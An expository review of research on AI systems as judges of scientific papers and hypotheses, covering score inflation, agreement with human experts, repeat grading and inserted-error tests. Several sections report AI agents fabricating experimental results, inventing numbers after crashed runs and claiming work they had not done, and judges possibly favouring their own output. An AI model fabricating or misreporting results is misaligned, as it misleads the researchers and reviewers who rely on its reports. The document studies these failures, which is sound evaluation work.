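AI judges seem to agree less with experts about ideas than about finished papers. Bao and colleagues asked scientists to rate hypotheses that AI models had proposed. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings. The researchers gave each model the puzzle and background from one of a scientist's own recent preprints, but not the scientist's hypothesis. The scientist then rated five of the models' suggestions from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their own willingness to pursue them.

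Bao and colleagues asked three AI judges to rate the same hypotheses with the same instructions. The best judge was o4-mini with web search, but no judge's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. Telling a judge to adopt a particular scientist's outlook helped in most cases, though it made the judge with web search less accurate on novelty.

The ceiling for this task is unknown because each scientist rated a separate set of hypotheses, so there were generally no second ratings from which to estimate R1. If these scientists were as reliable as the reviewers in the archives, with an R1 between 0.18 and 0.34, a perfect judge would reach a correlation of 0.42 to 0.58, and 0.35 would be a respectable result. But the scientists may have been more reliable, since they were experts rating ideas about their own topic. They also knew that AI had written the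 hypotheses, which the AI judges could not take into account in the same way.

When the judges chose directly between two hypotheses, they picked the one the scientist had rated higher 53% to 61% of the time, only slightly better than chance. Their choices also changed when Bao and colleagues reworded the question without changing its meaning. The researchers then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' preferences. Its accuracy on new pairs was 62% to 69% in biology and 62% to 67% in social science, depending on the dimension.

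Bao and colleagues say that the trained model exceeds the 61% agreement they found between conference reviewers, but this doesn't show that the model judges hypotheses better than another scientist would. The 61% comes from comparing scores given by different people, whereas the same scientist rated both hypotheses in each pair, which makes their order easier to predict.

### Inflated scores

The clearest difference between AI judges and human reviewers is that AI judges give higher scores. At ICLR 2026, human reviewers averaged 4.3 out of 10. In the test by Baumann and colleagues, GPT-5.1 averaged 7.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 6.1, although they were told to keep "incredibly high standards". On ICLR's scale, a 6 means a paper is slightly above the acceptance threshold, so both models rated the average submission as good enough to accept.

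Other studies found the same tendency. *GUIDE* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) found that off-the-shelf models mostly gave vague praise when they assessed research ideas, and rarely criticised them. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the AI judges put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, whereas scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Explicitly encouraging the judges to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points on the nine-point scale.

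Not every AI judge is lenient, however. Yamada and colleagues gave several models the same reviewing prompt, without merging multiple reviews, and their severity varied enormously:

| Judge | Rejected papers wrongly accepted | Accepted papers wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 3% |
| o4-mini | 45% | 15% |
| o4-mini, told to reject if in doubt | 18% | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 15% | 65% |
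| GPT-4o | 3% | 88% |

These figures have margins of error of up to about 11 points, but the models differ by far more than that. When told to reject papers if in doubt, o4-mini wrongly accepted about as many papers as the NeurIPS committee did and wrongly rejected somewhat fewer. Yamada and colleagues could therefore have lowered the Automated Reviewer's rate of false acceptances.

If an AI judge inflates every score by the same amount, its rankings stay intact but a fixed passing mark becomes meaningless. Before the AIPR test, Georgantas had set a score of 60 as the cutoff for predicting acceptance. The lowest score from the GPT-5.4 version was 58, so nearly every paper passed, and balanced accuracy was 51%, barely better than chance. The same scores still ranked papers well, with an AUC of 0.87. A cutoff just above 70 would have worked much better, but finding it requires a set of papers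 with known outcomes.

Georgantas defends these bunched scores, arguing that a stable score close to a venue's standard is easier to act on than one that varies widely between runs. That may be true for AIPR, whose scores still put papers in roughly the right order. But bunching loses information when it produces ties. When Bao and colleagues used the web-searching judge's separate ratings to pick the more novel of two hypotheses, the picks were right only 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Many of the ratings were nearly identical, and a tie could not count as a correct answer.

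Recalibration also can't correct a judge that scores some kinds of work more leniently than others. Bao and colleagues had two models rate the novelty of both the scientists' hypotheses and the AI-generated ones. DeepSeek-R1's ratings averaged 7.3 for the AI-generated hypotheses and 6.2 for the scientists', while Gemini 2.5 Flash's averaged 6.7 and 4.4. The scientists rated only the AI-generated hypotheses, so there is no human comparison to check the models' preference against. If the preference is a bias, a judge calibrated on human-written papers would still overrate machine-written ones.

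## AI judges compared with experts grading machine-written research

Researchers can test whether an AI judge overrates machine-written research by having experts grade the same work. The few studies that have done this asked their experts very different questions, from whether a program produced a particular result to whether a paper is good science. The judges agreed with the experts far better on the first kind of question than on the second.

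### Replications graded item by item

An early large test was PaperBench, a replication benchmark OpenAI released in 2025. Agents had to write their own code instead of using the original authors'. Starace and colleagues wrote rubrics with three kinds of pass-or-fail item. An agent passes a code item if its program correctly implements something the paper describes, an execution item if a particular experiment ran, and a result item if the experiment's output agrees with the paper. A fresh computer reruns the agent's code before grading, so the judge can tell real output from numbers the agent typed into a file. Each rubric took several weeks to write, partly because Starace and colleagues kept dividing the requirements until they thought an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes.

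To compare possible judges, they graded partial replications of five papers by hand and treated their own grades as correct. They call this test JudgeEval. The table shows each judge's F1 score, averaged over the papers:

| Judge | All items | Code | Execution | Results | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
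| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

They chose o3-mini, which did almost as well as o1 at about a twelfth of the cost. Both models are long out of date, and current ones would probably score higher.

The o3-mini judge's scores on each kind of item are more informative than its overall score. It did best when it could look up the answer in an output file, and worst when it had to decide from the source code whether a program was correct. But agents earned most of their points on code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent in the main test, scored 35% on code items and less than 2% on each of the other two kinds, so its overall score of 21% came almost entirely from the items the judge graded least reliably.

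It is also unclear how much better than 0.83 a judge could do, because Starace and colleagues report no second set of human grades. They write that the judge is less accurate than an expert, but they assumed that their own grades were perfect. The judge was nearly as good as a person if a second expert would have scored 0.85 against the first, but it made many avoidable mistakes if that expert would have scored 0.98. Two people will rarely disagree about a number in a log, but they can easily disagree about whether a long program implements a method correctly. Some of the judge's apparent errors on code may therefore be the human grader's.

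### Scores for complete papers

In *MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), agents propose an idea, test it and write a paper on each of 201 topics from workshops at three machine-learning conferences. The judge averages the scores of two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which separately rate each paper from 1 to 10 for clarity, novelty, soundness, significance and overall quality. To validate the judge, the researchers had ten people who had reviewed for major conferences score papers on the same scale, with two people grading each paper.

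Chen and colleagues compared how far the judge's scores were from each reviewer's with how far the two reviewers' scores were from each other. They found no statistically significant difference on any of the five criteria and concluded that the judge is closely aligned with human reviewers. At best, this would make the judge only as good as one noisy reviewer. The test does not establish even that, because a study this small can easily miss a real difference.

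A more serious problem is that a judge can have small gaps without being able to tell good papers from bad ones. Suppose a judge gives every paper the same score, equal to the reviewers' overall average. If V is the variance of the papers' true scores and E is the variance of one reviewer's errors, then:

variance of the gap between two reviewers = 2E

variance of the gap between a reviewer and the constant judge = V + E

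The constant judge's scores are closer to a reviewer's than a second reviewer's are whenever V is smaller than E, that is, when the single-reviewer reliability (R1) is below 0.5. In the archives of journals, funders and conferences, R1 is well below that. With an R1 of 0.3, the constant judge's typical gap from a reviewer would be 15% smaller than the gap between two reviewers, although it never reads a paper. The judge in MLR-Bench did vary its scores, but this test, unlike a correlation, could not have shown whether it varied them in the right direction.

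Averaging the two models also hides how much they disagreed. Over the 30 papers from the complete runs, Gemini's soundness scores averaged 2.3 and Claude's averaged 5.2. Their combined average of 3.7 is fairly close to the human reviewers' 4.4, partly because Gemini was much harsher than the reviewers and Claude was somewhat more lenient. When Chen and colleagues compared their own agent, MLR-Agent, with a system from another team on ten topics, the two models put them in opposite orders:

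| Judge | AI Scientist-v2 | MLR-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 4.25 | 3.95 |

The agents' average scores are about equal, but each model scored one agent far higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also ran the experiments for MLR-Agent, so its higher score for that agent may partly reflect a bias toward its own work.

### Fabricated results

In MLR-Bench, the judge received the agent's code with each paper, while the human reviewers relied mainly on the text. In 8 of 10 tasks, the judge found that Claude Code, the agent that ran the experiments, had reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data. Typically, an experiment crashed and the agent generated plausible numbers instead of reporting the failure, even when explicitly told not to.

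The reviewers caught some of these cases from the numbers alone. One noticed that random sampling should have scored about 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. Chen and colleagues say the judge caught more because it could see what the code had done. In a separate check of ten papers from each of the two agents, human annotators checked the evidence for problems the judge models had flagged. They confirmed fabricated results in more than half of each agent's papers, and in almost all of those by AI Scientist-v2. The annotators didn't look for other problems, so there may have been more.

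The judge's lower average soundness score may therefore be more accurate than the reviewers', but a validation study that treats human scores as correct would count the difference as the judge's error.

### Open problems with conditions set by scientists

Lee and colleagues tried to make open-ended research almost as easy to grade as a replication. Their benchmark, released in October 2026, contains 15 unsolved problems in fields such as plasma physics, quantum computing and materials science. The problems come from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Some require a method that beats an existing one. About half are more exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

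For each problem, an AI model turned the scientist's conditions into a task description and two rubrics. The scientists then corrected these, making 112 edits in all. The direction rubric covers what a successful follow-up must deliver and establish. The integrity rubric covers faults that would make a submission untrustworthy regardless of its results, such as reporting numbers that do not appear in the experiment logs. The task description states all of these conditions, so an agent does not have to guess what the scientist wanted.

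A valid submission must satisfy every item of the integrity rubric, include all the required files and analyses, and meet all of the scientist's conditions for success. Nine agents attempted each problem with no time limit, which produced 135 submissions. The judge, an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, graded every submission four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed in at least three gradings.

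None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the integrity test. The 21 that passed it came from GPT-6 Astra (11), GPT-5.6 Sol (6) and Claude Opus 5.5 (4). Only one submission was complete, and none met all of its scientist's conditions for success. The judge found 90 papers that did not match their code, 85 with numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 that claimed work the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

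Because a single failed item fails the whole submission, the agents look more alike than they were. GPT-6 Astra passed 98% of the integrity items and 84% of the direction items, compared with 54% and 44% for GLM-5.3, the weakest agent. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its lead could partly come from grading its own work leniently.

### The expert check

Lee and colleagues then asked the scientists to read some of the papers. Each scientist received three follow-ups to their own paper, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, without being told which agent wrote which. For each follow-up, they said whether it had met the goal, what major weaknesses they would point out as a reviewer, and whether it was anywhere near their own paper in quality or impact.

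The researchers split the answers into separate criticisms. For each criticism, they checked whether any rubric item dealt with it and, if so, whether the judge's verdict agreed with the expert's:

| Question | Criticisms | Share the rubrics cover | Judge agrees, where covered | Judge agrees, out of all criticisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it meet the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 41 of 41 (100%) |
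| Major weaknesses | 133 | 97% | 80% | 104 of 133 (78%) |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 89% | 69% | 35 of 73 (48%) |

The two middle columns are averages of the percentages for individual papers. The last column gives every criticism equal weight and counts those the rubrics missed as failures to agree. On quality and impact, the rubrics and judge together reproduced fewer than half of the experts' criticisms. This is much lower than the 69% average because the rubrics missed the most when an expert made many criticisms. The averages are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 68% to 91% for the 80% figure and 54% to 83% for the 69% figure, so chance could explain some of the drop between them.

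The perfect result on the first question is less impressive than it looks. The judge found that no submission met all of its scientist's conditions. If the judge and the experts agreed every time, the experts presumably also said no every time, and a judge that failed every paper without reading it would have matched them too. The experts were also applying conditions they had set themselves. The result does show that they did not change their minds about those conditions after reading an actual attempt.

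The figures for weaknesses are better evidence that the judge can tell good work from flawed work. The check counted only problems that an expert had raised, so a judge that failed every rubric item would have scored 100% on the criticisms the rubrics covered. But the actual judge passed between 67% and 75% of the direction items in these three agents' submissions and still agreed with the experts on 80% of the weaknesses, so it must have failed many of the right items. How often it also reported a problem that the expert would have dismissed is unknown.

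The experts did not check the benchmark's most striking result, the 114 integrity failures. None of their three questions was about whether a paper was honest, which is hard to tell without comparing the paper with its code and logs. Lee and colleagues inspected the records of 64 runs themselves, but they were looking for the causes of failure and did not regrade the integrity items. In 58 of those runs, the agent had accepted weak or contradictory evidence that its work was finished, which makes false claims of completed work plausible. The experts also read nothing by GPT-6 Astra, so their answers cannot show whether the judge favoured its own papers.

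### Criticisms that a rubric cannot capture

Some of the experts' criticisms had no matching rubric item. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story" and do not guide the reader through the findings. A rubric could include an item about this, but it would only restate the question of whether the paper tells a story, because no list of features defines that.

In another case, the rubric covered the criticism but the judge still missed it. A materials scientist objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. Two rubric items covered this, one on whether published literature supported the motivation for the method and the other on how substantively the paper engaged with that literature. The judge gave both a good rating with high confidence and listed the existing methods the paper compared with its own. The expert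 wanted those comparisons to explain why the new method took the form it did.

The judge had confirmed that the paper discussed earlier work, while the expert was asking whether that discussion supported the argument. A more detailed rubric might not fix this, because the judge could also answer an easier version of each new item. Lee and colleagues conclude that their rubrics are a reliable check on the conditions a scientist sets, but that experts are still needed to judge scientific merit.

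### Authors grading attempts at their own question

Kirgis and colleagues had only one expert review each paper, but chose people who knew the research question unusually well. In their "shadow evaluation," an agent works on the central question of an unpublished paper, and one of that paper's authors reviews the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the reviewer has already spent months on the problem.

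They reported two such evaluations in July 2026. In each, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and access to GPUs. In the first, the agent investigated whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. In the second, it looked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. The reviewers gave the first paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the second 1 out of 6 (strong reject). They found both papers hard to follow and thought the experiments did not support the conclusions. In the second paper, the agent had tried a handful of signals that failed and concluded that no signal of that type could work.

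The agents had collected AI reviews of their drafts while they worked. A separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, but its usual verdict of "Weak Reject" was milder than either author's. The agents also used outside reviewing tools, including the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this recommendation too much weight in their final reports.

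The AI reviews raised many of the same problems as the authors. Kirgis and colleagues list eight core criticisms from the two authors and put a passage from the agent's final AI review beside each. Some matches are close. The first paper's author thought the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied, and the AI review used the same word. The author also suspected that counting trait-related words was a circular measure for a model trained on text full of such words, and the AI review questioned what the word list measured. Other matches are looser. The second paper's author complained of unclear writing and insufficient validation, but the passage beside this criticism covers only the validation.

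The authors and the AI reviewers differed more in how much importance they gave each problem. The AI reviews listed the flaws that the authors considered fatal alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to redesign the experiments. An AI judge could similarly identify every major problem with a paper and still give it the wrong score.

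Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish how accurate the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection. The reviewers may have recognised bad research, or they may reject almost everything. Giving them the human authors' own papers on the same questions would have been a useful test. If the AI reviewers had rejected those papers as harshly, their verdicts on the agents' papers would be little evidence that they can recognise bad research.

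### A single expert who knows the authorship

An expert who has worked on the same question can see problems that an ordinary reviewer would miss. The reviewer of the second paper had found in earlier work that the agent's signals fail, and recognised that its proposed alternative largely repeated two published methods. A conference reviewer with only a few hours might have accepted that alternative as new.

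But these reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they could compare the papers with their own answers. The reviewer of the first paper added, in a side comment not meant for the review, that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper". That criticism may be fair, but a reviewer could also make it of an agent that found a good answer of a different kind. Both reviewers also co-authored the study by Kirgis and colleagues. The study's core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence, and that this could have affected the study's design and interpretation.

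A single score also doesn't show how much another expert's score might differ. That probably doesn't matter for these two papers, because both reviewers were confident, the scores were very low, and both papers exceeded the page limit, for which NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. For a paper near the acceptance line, one score from a reviewer who knew an AI had written it would be much weaker evidence.

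### Choosing between two reports

*The Alien Space of Science* used many readers with less specialised knowledge. An automated system developed 40 research ideas, ran experiments on them and wrote reports. A judge based on GPT-5.5 then picked the better report in 224 comparisons, which the paper used to rank four methods of generating the ideas.

The 50 readers who checked the judge used the same criteria as the judge and did not know which method had produced which report. The judge agreed with individual readers more often than the readers agreed with each other (68% against 58%), and its choice matched the majority of the five readers on 8 of the 10 pairs.

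Matching 8 of the 10 majorities is about as good as possible. If every pair split readers 70 to 30, as the 58% suggests, the majority of five readers would favour the more popular report 84% of the time, so even a judge that always picked that report would typically match only 8 or 9 majorities. But a judge that guessed would match at least 8 about 5% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the GPT-5.5 judge's true rate of agreement with majorities runs from 44% to 97%. The ranking from 224 comparisons therefore depends on a judge whose accuracy is very uncertain.

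### Why agreement falls

Percentages of matching criticisms, F1 scores and choices between pairs are on different scales, so comparing numbers across studies tells us little. The best evidence of a pattern comes from studies in which one judge answered several kinds of question about the same works. In two such studies, agreement was lower when the question depended less on a stated requirement and more on an opinion about the work. In PaperBench, o3-mini's F1 score was 0.94 for results it could look up and 0.72 for the correctness of code. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the share of all criticisms on which the judge agreed was 100% for the scientist's stated goal, 78% for major weaknesses and 48% for quality and impact.

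This may be because AI judges are worse at assessing scientific merit than at checking requirements. With the materials science paper, for example, the judge correctly reported what the paper contained but overlooked a weakness in its argument. But human experts also agree less about merit. In the grant reviews that Forscher and colleagues studied, reviewers agreed less about the importance of the research than about the proposals overall. The readers who chose between machine-written reports agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

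Lee and colleagues had only one expert review each paper, so they cannot distinguish between these explanations. If a second scientist would have shared only half of the first one's criticisms about quality and impact, the judge's 48% would be about as good as a human's. If the second scientist would have shared 90%, the judge would be missing problems that are obvious to people in the field. Having a second scientist review even some of the same papers would help settle this.

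Nearly all the machine-written papers in these studies had serious faults, so the studies mostly tested whether judges notice faults. They provide almost no evidence on whether a judge can recognise a good machine-written paper, or tell a competent one from an important one. To test that, researchers would need to include stronger work, such as unpublished papers by human scientists, and conceal each paper's authorship from both the judge and the experts.

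## Tests that do not depend on human scores

Human scores are so noisy that comparing a judge with them often fails to show how good the judge is. Researchers can avoid this problem with tests where they know in advance how a judge should respond. If a judge grades the same paper twice, the grades should match. If someone inserts an error into the paper, the judge should find it. If someone rewrites the prose without changing the science, the score for soundness should stay the same. Failing any of these tests is clear evidence against a judge, but passing one is weaker evidence in its favor, because a judge that gave every paper a 5 would pass the first and third.

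### Grading the same work again

Repeatability is easier to test in an AI judge than in a human reviewer, who would probably remember the paper. Lee and colleagues had two judges, one built on GPT-6 Astra and one on Claude Opus 5.5, grade the same 52 agent-written submissions four times each. The table shows how often all four gradings matched:

| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |
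| Whether the submission is honest | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Whether it is honest and complete | 100% | 78.8% |
| Whether it also meets the scientist's conditions | 100% | 98.1% |
| Single items on what the work must deliver | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Single items on integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |

The Claude judge was more consistent than the GPT-6 Astra judge on single rubric items but much less consistent on whole submissions. This can happen because a submission must pass every relevant item, so changing one verdict makes no difference if the submission fails ten items but turns a fail into a pass if it fails only one. Lee and colleagues suggest that the Claude judge's inconsistencies fell more often on these decisive items. Leniency may be part of the reason, since the Claude judge sometimes accepted a submission as honest and complete and the GPT-6 Astra judge never did. The Claude judge therefore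 probably had more submissions near the boundary between passing and failing.

The Claude judge's gradings of one of the 52 submissions disagreed on whether it met all three conditions, so at least one grading must have passed it. Someone who used that judge and graded each submission only once might therefore have reported a valid submission, whereas the benchmark's published count is zero.

Repeat grading also gives a minimum error rate. When four gradings of the same submission don't all match, at least one must be wrong. The Claude judge gave mixed overall grades to 22 submissions, so at least 22 of its 208 grades (11%) were wrong. The minimum for GPT-6 Astra is 7 of 208 (3%). The true rates could be much higher, because four matching grades can all be wrong. The benchmark requires an item to pass in at least three of four gradings, which reduces random variation but can't correct a mistake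 the judge makes every time.

### Agreement between different models

One obvious way to check whether a model's grades are consistently wrong is to compare them with a different model's. On the 60 ICLR papers that Baumann and colleagues tested, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49 (95% confidence interval about 0.27 to 0.66), compared with 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers.

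This could mean that AI judges are more reliable than people, but the models agree with each other more than their agreement with people can explain. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with those of individual reviewers at 0.26, and Claude's at 0.12. Suppose that the models had nothing in common except their ability to recognise the quality that human reviewers also recognise. The correlation between them would then be the product of these two figures, divided by the reliability of a single ICLR reviewer (R1):

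0.26 × 0.12 / 0.18 = 0.17

The actual correlation is nearly three times as high. With 60 papers this calculation is rough, but it suggests that most of the agreement comes from something that both models respond to and human reviewers do not. The correlation alone can't show whether this is real quality that busy reviewers miss, such as whether the numbers in a paper are consistent, or a shared habit, such as a preference for a certain style of writing. The models could share such habits because developers train them on similar text.

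The written reviews give some support to the second explanation. Baumann and colleagues converted each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, then measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. Two reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.88 if AI models wrote them and 0.81 if people did. For the weaknesses and questions alone, the difference was larger, with averages of 0.84 for AI models and 0.66 for people.

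AI reviews of different papers also resembled each other more than human reviews did. The average similarity was 0.65 for GPT-5.1's reviews and 0.47 for human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 22% of the papers, while no phrase of similar length appeared in even 1% of a sample of human and AI-assisted reviews. Because that question could be asked about almost any paper, it is little evidence that the reviewer has understood the paper under review.

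Part of this similarity comes from the test, because both models had the same instructions and a fixed format. The AI-generated reviews that people submitted to ICLR, presumably written with many different prompts, were only slightly more alike across papers than the other reviews (0.49 versus 0.47). Their most common phrase appeared in fewer than 1% of them.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, compared AI committees with the human committees at NeurIPS. Each AI committee was a single model that repeatedly chose the better of two papers. A rating system turned its choices into a ranking, and the top quarter of the papers counted as accepted. The models were OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Committees built on models from the same company disagreed least. Many pairs from different companies also disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees,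 which disagreed on 23% to 26% of papers. But some pairs from different companies disagreed more often than two committees choosing at random, which would disagree on 37.5% of papers if each accepted a quarter of them (2 × 0.25 × 0.75).

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation can be significantly more consistent than human peer review. The comparison favours the models because one model judged every paper on an AI committee, while different people reviewed different papers at NeurIPS. Differences in severity between reviewers therefore affect the human figures but not the AI figures. Agreement was also strongest among models from the same company, which is another reason for doubt. If the models agreed because they recognised good research, a capable model from another company should agree with them nearly as well. The pattern looks more like the product of shared training, though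 differences in the models' ability could also contribute.

### Finding inserted errors

To pass an inserted-error test, a judge has to find a specific error, so consistency alone isn't enough. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, developed such a test for a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. In the pilot, each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review in addition to its human reviews. The reviewing system, built on GPT-5, examined five aspects of each paper in separate stages, drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

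For the test, Biswas and colleagues took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had another model, GPT-5.4, write weaknesses into them. This produced 783 altered copies with one weakness each. Some weaknesses affected a paper's story, meaning how well its problem, claims and evidence fit together. Others affected its presentation, its evaluations (by removing an important comparison, for example), its correctness or its significance relative to earlier work. An AI judge then decided whether each review had identified the inserted weakness. As a baseline, the researchers generated reviews with a single prompt and no separate stages. Two people also checked whether a sample of the weaknesses were worth raising in a review:

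| Type of weakness | Single prompt found | AAAI system found | Worth raising, according to both people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% | 5 of 6 |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% | 3 of 7 |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% | 5 of 8 |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% | 6 of 7 |
| Significance | 26% | 45% | 3 of 7 |
| All | 43% | 64% | 22 of 35 |

The AAAI system was better than the single prompt on every type of weakness, but the 64% is hard to interpret. Only 63% of the sampled weaknesses were worth raising according to both people, so an excellent reviewer who ignored the trivial ones might also score about 63%. The sample of 35 is too small to say exactly how many of the 783 were trivial. The AI judge's verdicts seem to be a smaller problem, since two other people checked 40 and agreed that 39 were correct.

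The system's final reviews mentioned only 45% of those weaknesses, although the stage that examined significance had caught 53%. A judge can therefore detect a flaw and still leave it out of its assessment.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* varied both the type of error and its severity. Its 357 errors, spread over 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, ranged from a misquoted value to a citation that reversed the original finding. Twelve AI reviewers took part, including Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves. It runs code to check numbers and looks up cited papers. Three of the models wrote reviews with a one-sentence prompt and again with detailed instructions:

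| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 12% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 37% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 61% | 64% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61% | 81% |
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% |
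| OpenReviewer-8B | 1% | 2% |

The margins of error are mostly between 5 and 9 points, so the choice of model clearly matters. OpenReviewer-8B, a model trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine-learning conferences, found almost no errors, even in machine-learning papers. Learning to write like a reviewer therefore does not seem to be enough to find errors. But OpenReviewer-8B is also much smaller than the leading models, which may be the main reason for its poor result.

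Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made them subtler, partly by deleting important information. The best of the 11 systems listed, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, then found 71 errors, and the worst found 30. Litvak cites a similar test across eight subject areas, in which the best system found 71.6% of the errors.

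Running the same model three times did not uncover more errors, but combining the findings of all the systems raised the total to 93. Each model therefore seems to miss certain errors consistently, which repeat grading would not reveal. No system found the other seven errors, all of which were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements about preregistration and about having reported every measure and excluded participant. Without them, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried several analyses and reported the best one.

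### False alarms and scores

A reviewer can do well on these tests by criticising everything. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort made 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 errors, while the weakest system made 125 comments. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were useful or wrong. The AAAI benchmark did not count false alarms either.

Counting false alarms requires reviews of the unaltered papers, but those papers contain errors too. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper in 2,500 published AI papers. Some of those may be false alarms, but a criticism of an unaltered paper can't be counted as wrong just because nobody inserted the problem.

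*Auditing AI peer reviewers* used AI panels and computer checks to assess each criticism of the unaltered papers. For most reviewers, they judged fewer than 10% of the criticisms clearly false. Criticisms of the mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of these were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A person checked the verdicts on inserted errors for one paper, but did not check false alarms.

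All three tests also measure what a reviewer writes, not the score it gives. The AAAI reviews contained no scores. A judge could mention a fatal error and still give the paper an 8, much as the AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues listed fatal flaws alongside minor ones. A more direct test would have a judge score the original and altered versions of each paper, to see whether the score drops and whether it drops further for worse errors.

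### What people thought of the AAAI reviews

The pilot at AAAI-26 also included a survey of authors, reviewers and the senior researchers who oversaw them, which drew 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage was in identifying technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to focus too much on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not.

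The survey is good evidence that many participants found the reviews helpful, but it doesn't show that an AI judge can score papers accurately. Respondents chose whether to take part and knew which reviews came from AI. They could value a review for its suggestions even if it misjudged the paper, and authors may have been more generous to a reviewer that could not give them a low score. Only 14% of the reviewers and senior researchers said the AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty, significance and impact poorly.

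### Changing the wording but not the science

Baumann and colleagues found that rewriting papers without doing any new research raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. This is less than the 1.2-point gap between the average scores given by GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it may be harder to remove. Using the same judge for every agent avoids differences in leniency between judges, but it would still favour an agent that writes in a style that judge scores highly.

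Some of the increase could be legitimate, because the AI reviewers were instructed to consider clarity. But when Baumann and colleagues inspected five papers whose scores had risen by at least a point, they found mostly changes of style, along with some invented content, including made-up experimental results in one paper. The AI reviewers saw only the paper, so they could not have checked these results against code or logs, but fabricated evidence still should not have raised the score.

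Wording can influence human judgments too. When Zhao and colleagues had a model revise the text of papers but not their results, human experts preferred the revised version 79% of the time, so it is unclear whether wording sways AI judges more than it sways people. Either way, a score meant to measure the soundness of research should not rise because of better prose.

A good judge should give a higher score when the research itself improves. In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had an agent revise 30 ICLR papers, 25 of which had been rejected, by running new experiments as well as editing the text. Scores from the AI reviewer that guided the revisions rose over five rounds. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the agent never saw, also scored the later versions higher.

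By the researchers' count, the agent resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out but only 2 of 18 in the underlying idea. This gap is expected, because the agent had instructions to keep each paper's central idea. The scores may have risen because the experiments improved, or because the two AI reviewers share a preference for the style of the new prose. Scoring a version with the new prose and the old results would help separate these explanations.

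### Originality and significance

None of these tests shows whether a judge can tell how original or important research is. Researchers can insert a wrong number because they know the right one, but they can't add a known amount of originality. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* leaves out novelty and significance for this reason. The AAAI benchmark has a significance category, but it tests whether a judge can find an inserted weakness, such as an exaggerated claim of novelty, which is a much narrower task than deciding whether a result matters.

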